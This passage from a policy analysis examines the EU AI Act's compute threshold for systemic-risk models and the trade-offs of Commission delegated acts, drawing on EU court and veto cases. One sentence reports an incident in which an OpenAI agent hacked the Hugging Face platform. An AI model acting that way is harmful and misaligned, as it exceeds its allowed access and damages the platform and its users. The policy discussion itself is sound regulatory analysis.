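The guidelines contain two more compute figures, which are not binding and which the Commission can change without a delegated act. The first is an indicator that a model is general-purpose if it uses more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the working paper had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure within months, explaining that several of the small models behind the original number were academic or non-profit research projects.

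The second figure concerns companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount and the original model has systemic risk, the guidelines use a third of the statutory threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also raise this fallback tenfold.

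A model can be classified differently than either figure would indicate if its actual abilities warrant it. The guidelines also affect the 10^25 threshold indirectly. For example, if the Commission decided to count a parent model's compute toward models distilled from it, some models would cross the threshold without any change to Article 51. The Court would ultimately decide whether that reading was correct.

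### The dispute so far

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states at the AI Board meeting on 18 September, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider proposals to simplify EU digital law. In October its in-house research centre, the JRC (2025), published six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

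An internal Commission note from early February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on reporting by the news service MLex. It was unclear whether this ruled out work on the criteria in 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were expected to exceed it in the coming months.

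Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the Act in July 2026, but they did not. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July, still gives the threshold as 10^25 and marks no amendment. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August. By early December there was no sign of a draft delegated act on the threshold. It was also unclear whether the Commission had designated any model below the threshold, although Article 52(6), reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

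### Raising the line to 10^26

The main argument for raising the threshold is the number of models above it. Epoch's list has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and it stops in mid-2025, so the total must now be higher. Of the 25 for which Epoch gives a compute estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10^26. The list includes GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and is no longer among the most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

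These totals may overstate the workload, because the guidelines treat all versions a provider builds on one main training run as a single model. Raising the threshold might also reduce the workload only temporarily. In 2025, Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

A more serious objection came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In early 2025 Anthropic had told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was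 not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

The word "most" in the disclosure means that the largest models could still exceed 10^26, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). According to the thread, the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. It may still differ from the EU's total, which also counts private synthetic data. McCandlish did not give a number for each model, but he expected a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models than one of 10^26, so some probably fall between the two.

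Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would end the presumption of high-impact capabilities for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and, on the Commission's reading of Article 52, the duty to notify. If a company released ten models in a year, three above 10^26 and seven between the two thresholds, the Commission would receive ten notifications under the current threshold and three under the higher one. It would have to find and assess the other seven models itself.

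The Commission could close much of this gap by designating models individually. Under Annex XIII, it could easily justify designating a Claude model that leads on tests and has tens of thousands of business customers, and it would know that the model exists. A strong model from a little-known developer would be harder to spot. The duties would also start later, since they would apply only once the Commission had informed the provider, perhaps after the model was in wide use. A small staff would have to prepare each designation, and the size of that staff is one of the main reasons for raising the threshold. On this evidence, 10^26 is a poor choice unless the Commission first develops a reliable way to find capable models below it.

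### Keeping the line at 10^25

A low compute threshold can work as a filter. Providers report their models, and the Commission then decides which ones to exempt. Flagging a model unnecessarily takes up the provider's time and creates paperwork, but a missed model may reach the public without the required risk assessment. Companies also know the threshold and can plan with it in mind.

The presumption becomes less accurate as more ordinary models cross the threshold. A European start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 would probably be well behind the leaders, yet it would have to comply with the extra duties until the Commission agreed to lift them. France and Germany have a point here. The only EU developer on Epoch's list is the French company Mistral, whose two listed models are estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

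The Commission could reduce this burden without changing the threshold. The guidelines currently require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. They could instead name a set of tests and state how far below the leading models a new model must score to get an exception. But if the Commission came to accept that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art, Article 51(3) would still require it to amend the threshold, even if it had made exceptions more generous.

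### Lowering the line

Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold than California's, but not for one below the EU's. When it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, it called that law's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish argued that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models, and gave the example of the Hugging Face incident in July, when an OpenAI agent hacked that AI-sharing platform. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes the company trains more efficiently. That makes the advice more credible, though Anthropic can also afford compliance better than a start-up can.

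Lowering the threshold below 10^25 would make sense if frontier models needed less compute than that. McCandlish said that some Claude models used considerably less than 10^26, but this could still mean several times 10^25. A lower threshold would also cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Epoch already lists 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 but cannot confidently place there, and the number of models covered would grow quickly as the threshold fell. Designation is a more precise way to cover the occasional small model with exceptional abilities.

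### Relying more on capabilities

The Act defines the class by capabilities, so measuring capabilities would be more direct. Article 51(3) allows the Commission to supplement benchmarks and indicators, and according to the guidelines, such a delegated act could create new grounds for notification. A model could then trigger the presumption by reaching a certain score, which would catch efficient models that fall below the compute threshold. McCandlish also wants regulation to consider capabilities and the pace of AI-assisted research, not only the size of a training run.

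The main difficulty is timing, because a company can estimate compute before training starts but can only test a model that already exists. Forecasts of test results help, and the guidelines already accept them from providers seeking an exception, but they are less certain than a computing budget. Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's full capabilities, and a provider that wants to stay outside the class has little reason to try hard.

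No single measure is likely to be enough. Developers can measure pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Total training compute at least includes that later stage.

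The Commission could keep 10^25 as an early trigger and add a short list of test scores that bring in more efficient models later. This seems the best of the options, because each measure would catch some models that the other misses. But the list would need more upkeep than a single number, because a score that only the leading models reach in January may be ordinary by December, and each change would need another delegated act.

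## Do these powers give up democratic control for speed?

Supporters of delegation argue that the Commission can update a law faster than Parliament and the Council can amend it. Critics answer that officials end up making political choices that belong to elected politicians. Both sides assume that the Commission will use its powers. As of December 2026, it had shown no sign of using its delegated powers under the AI Act, so an assessment also has to consider inaction.

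### The case for delegation

The AI Act's history supports delegation. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before it entered into force more than three years later. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, cite this as an example of the "technology pacing problem", in which law falls behind the technology it regulates. They want authorities to treat the Act as a framework for learning and to use what they learn to shape later rules.

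Novelli, Hacker and colleagues defend delegated acts more directly in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024). They consider the power to adjust thresholds, benchmarks and indicators essential because developers are building smaller models that achieve more with less compute. They already thought the 10^25 threshold was quickly becoming outdated. Craig's general reasons for delegation also apply here. The Commission has the AI Office and a scientific panel to advise it, while few MEPs have comparable technical help.

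### The case against

Craig's warning that details can be as controversial as the law itself also applies to the AI Act. For example, experts can estimate how often an insurer's pricing model disadvantages poorer customers, but how much unfairness justifies the cost of regulating it is a political question.

Parliament and the Council also have to accept or reject a delegated act as a whole. Suppose the Commission added disability insurance, car insurance and debt collection to the high-risk list in one act. A majority of MEPs who wanted the first two but not the third would have to take all three or none. In ordinary legislation, Parliament and the Council can bargain over individual provisions. For example, the Commission proposed in 2025 that providers no longer have to register listed systems they consider exempt. The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text*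 (2026) kept the registration but shortened the form, and the final law does the same.

MEPs also have limited time and staff to scrutinise delegated acts. They normally have three months to study an act, draft an objection and find a majority of all members, while also working on other laws.

Companies that can afford specialists have an advantage when officials settle rules in technical meetings. The evidence from research on the AI Act is about technical standards, which the European standards bodies write, rather than delegated acts. Lewis and colleagues point out that large multinationals do most of the standards work because smaller firms, academics and campaign groups struggle to keep up. Something similar could happen with delegated acts, although Parliament's experts can attend the preparatory meetings, which gives outsiders at least one other way to influence the rules.

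### Why Parliament and the Council prefer different instruments

Parliament has generally preferred delegated acts because it can veto them but can only comment on implementing acts. The Council has generally preferred implementing acts because national officials can negotiate the draft in committee and vote on it before the Commission adopts it. Governments also need fewer votes to block an implementing act than to object to a delegated one.

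These are only tendencies. In C-427/12, a case about biocide fees, Parliament and the Council together defended the implementing power the Commission was challenging.

### Parliament's failed veto on gas and nuclear energy

In March 2022 the Commission adopted a delegated act that classed certain gas and nuclear activities as sustainable investments under the EU taxonomy, a classification meant to steer private money towards climate goals. Some MEPs tried to block the act that July. Their objection needed 353 votes to pass. According to the European Parliament's *Taxonomy* (2022), 278 MEPs voted for it, 328 voted against and 33 abstained.

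The objection therefore fell 75 votes short, but it would also have failed under a simple majority. Some opponents may have stayed away because they thought 353 votes were out of reach. That seems unlikely to have changed the result, because World Nuclear News' *European Parliament backs nuclear and gas in EU taxonomy* put the number of absent MEPs at 65 and reported speculation before the vote that it would be too close to call. Parliament had a real chance to stop the act, but most MEPs who voted chose not to.

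Austria then asked the EU's General Court to annul the act (case T-625/22). The court dismissed the case in September 2025, three and a half years after the Commission adopted the act. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), the Commission had stayed within powers the legislature had properly given it. The judges also accepted the Commission's view that no low-carbon alternative could yet meet energy demand continuously and at sufficient scale.

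EREF's *EU Court ruling on Taxonomy sets dangerous precedent for sustainable finance* (2025) criticised the "broad leeway" the ruling gives the Commission. EREF represents the renewable energy industry, which competes with gas and nuclear for investment, but its concern is reasonable. If the legislators delegate a broad power and then fail to object, judges are unlikely to block the Commission's use of it. The AI Act's power to amend the high-risk list is narrower, because a court can check whether a new use falls under one of the eight area headings, but the power to change the compute threshold has no comparable limit.

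### The Council's successful veto in 2019

In March 2019, the Council rejected a delegated act in which the Commission had listed 23 countries and territories as having a high risk of money laundering and terrorist financing. Before the formal vote, 27 of the then 28 member states already opposed the list, according to Agence Europe's *Member States will officially reject list of non-EU countries*. Rejection required only 21 states with 65% of the population, and the final decision was unanimous.

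In a statement republished by the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina (2019), the Council complained that the process was not transparent and did not respect the listed countries' right to be heard. It probably had other reasons too. Wahl reported in the legal journal eucrim that governments feared pressure from trade partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United States, which had four territories on the list. MEPs supported the Commission. A government that objected to only one entry could not remove it and had to reject all 23.

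Parliament had also vetoed earlier versions, rejecting three attempts in 2016 and 2017 before accepting a list in 2018, according to Agence Europe's *Commission supported by European Parliament defends tooth and nail its list*. Each institution can therefore stop a delegated act when it cares enough about it. But these disputes were prominent, so they are poor evidence of how closely anyone reads an obscure act. Many changes to the AI Act's annexes on documentation would probably attract little attention.

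### Is a delegated act faster than a new law?

The table measures each procedure from the first public text to entry into force. No one has yet completed a delegated act under the AI Act, so the last two rows are estimates. They assume that the Commission will adopt a draft 130 days after publishing it, as it did with Implementing Regulation 2026/1755.

| Measure | First public text | In force | Time |
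|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | About 1,200 days |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 19 November 2025 | 27 July 2026 | 250 days |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | 12 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 151 days |
| Delegated act, three months for objections | Hypothetical | Hypothetical | At least 220 days |
| Delegated act, six months for objections | Hypothetical | Hypothetical | At least 310 days |

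The AI Act itself imposes only one waiting period on a delegated act, the objection period, which Parliament and the Council can cut short. Even so, the Omnibus took only about a month longer than the estimate for an ordinary delegated act, and less time than one with an extended objection period.

The Omnibus moved quickly at every stage. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) was ready by 5 March, and Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

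The EU's legislators had an unusually strong reason to hurry, because most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponing them entered into force six days before that date. The Commission also skipped a full impact assessment because it considered its proposals technical. An amendment adding costly duties would have had powerful opponents and no such deadline, so it could easily have taken years, as the original Act did.

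There are too few cases to establish a typical speed for any of the procedures, but they do show that legislation is not always too slow. Regulation 2026/1755 is also an imperfect comparison because it deals with procedure and did not change the AI Act.

Fast legislation also weakens democratic control. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) shows that two right-wing groups tabled 14 amendments to the negotiated text. Parliament could vote on them only if it first adopted a procedural motion, and it adopted only the agreed package. Most MEPs thus faced a yes-or-no choice in June, much as they would with a delegated act. Unlike with a delegated act, however, Parliament had already voted on its own amendments in March and sent negotiators to defend them.

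### What the legislators decided for themselves in 2026

The Omnibus also shows which decisions Parliament and the Council were willing to leave to the Commission. The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have let the Commission decide when the high-risk rules started. The rules would have applied to Annex III uses six months after the Commission confirmed that companies had enough support, such as technical standards or guidelines, and to Annex I products twelve months after. Without that confirmation, they would have started on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

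The legislators dropped the mechanism and kept the two final dates. In practice, this removed only the possibility of an earlier start. For Annex III, the Commission would have had to confirm before 2 June 2027 to bring the start forward. If it had confirmed on 1 March 2027, for example, the rules would have applied from 1 September, three months before the fixed date.

The final text does not directly explain why the legislators dropped the mechanism. The closest it comes is in recital 40 of the Omnibus, where they ask the Commission to have the support measures ready in time "to ensure legal certainty and to avoid further delays". Fixed dates make planning easier, whereas under the proposal a company could have had as little as six months' notice.

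There is also a good democratic argument for fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, the pace of work on standards could have affected when the law began to apply. Large companies dominate that work and have to comply with the law, so they might have gained from delay, though only until the plan's final dates.

The drawback is that the rules may start before companies have the standards they need. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. If the others are late again, only another amendment can change the dates when the rules start.

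Parliament and the Council added the new prohibitions to the Commission's proposal because "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into sexual images, had created what they called an "urgent need" for an explicit ban. They had to balance the protection of victims against freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people, but exempts material made with their consent and providers of general image generators that have reasonable safeguards. The Court reserved this kind of balancing for the legislature in C-355/10.

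The Commission had wanted to specify the AI Office's powers over AI systems, including fines, through implementing acts. Parliament and the Council wrote the main powers and safeguards into the Act instead. The powers include on-site inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The legislators left the Commission to settle practical matters, such as how a company gets access to its file.

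However, they did not oppose delegation in general. In Article 2(13), they added a power to limit duplicate duties for products, which the Commission had not proposed. They also required the Commission to adopt delegated acts that build the AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Both tasks involve fitting long technical laws together and have a deadline.

### Can anyone force the Commission to act?

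A veto does not help if the Commission proposes nothing. The leading case is Sweden v Commission (T-521/14). An EU law on biocides (chemicals that kill pests and germs) required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 setting out criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, which are substances that interfere with hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, and Sweden sued in July 2014. The Council intervened on Sweden's side (Council of the European Union, *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission*, 2016), as did Parliament (Greens/EFA, *Court decision on endocrine disrupters*, 2015).

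The General Court ruled against the Commission in December 2015. In its press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) described the duty as "clear, precise and unconditional". The judges rejected both of the Commission's main excuses:

- **Criticism of its draft:** Critics had attacked the proposed criteria as unscientific and bad for the internal market. The court called this irrelevant to the deadline, in a passage quoted in Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs Sweden wins court case against European Commission*.
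- **The need for more study:** The Commission wanted to finish an impact assessment first. The biocides law did not require one, and doing one anyway did not extend the deadline, as Health Care Without Harm's *European Commission 'Breached Law' on EDCs Criteria Definition Delay* explains.

Roger (2017), in *Endocrine Disrupting Chemical Wars*, calls the failure obvious but considers the court's reasoning important. But the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, almost two years after the court victory.

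This reasoning would apply most easily to Article 2(13), which has a deadline of 2 August 2027. It is much harder to apply to the compute threshold, because a claimant would first have to prove that a change had become "necessary" under Article 51(3). The Commission could point to the dispute over whether to raise or lower the threshold, and a court would probably give it wide discretion on a question this technical.

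Part of the judgment could still help if the Commission itself published a finding that the 10^25 threshold no longer reflected the state of the art. The condition in Article 51(3) would then be met, and the Commission could not wait indefinitely because companies disliked its draft or because it wanted another study. Since the article sets no date, there would still be room to argue about how much delay is reasonable. The same reasoning applies to Article 6(7), under which the Commission must delete an exemption once reliable evidence shows that the deletion is needed for protection.

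Where the Commission "may" use a power, such as adding a use to the high-risk list, it has no duty that a court could enforce. A claimant could at most sue over a missed yearly review, and winning would lead to a report rather than an amendment. Individuals and companies would also struggle to bring such a case, because Article 265 TFEU mainly lets member states and EU institutions do so.

### Possible remedies

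Fixed review dates would address the weakness in Article 51(3). The legislators could require the Commission to decide by 1 March each year whether the threshold still reflects the state of the art. They should not require it to change the threshold every year, since that would produce pointless amendments. Sweden v Commission suggests that a court would enforce such a deadline, though not quickly.

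A decision not to act would be much more useful if the Commission published its reasons. It already explains its position on the high-risk list, but the yearly review does not cover the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In a short document, the Commission could state how many models exceed the threshold, which capable models fall below it and why the Commission has not changed it. Outside researchers could then check the reasoning, and a member state would have something specific to challenge. This would take little extra work, because officials need most of that information to supervise the models anyway.

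Sunset clauses are riskier. If the threshold expired unless the Commission renewed it, a delay would end the presumption for every model above the threshold, so companies would have a reason to encourage delay. A clause that ended the Commission's power would be safer for the public but would do nothing to update the law, and Parliament and the Council can already end that power at its five-yearly renewal. A better approach is a default that still protects people if the Commission does nothing, like the final dates for the high-risk rules in the Commission's own proposal.

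Earlier parliamentary scrutiny would help with the all-or-nothing veto. MEPs could hold a public hearing on a draft delegated act and vote on recommendations while the Commission can still change the text. The recommendations would not be binding, but the Commission would have good reason to consider them if it expected a close vote on an objection. A hearing might add a few weeks, but Parliament could make up that time by agreeing early not to object.
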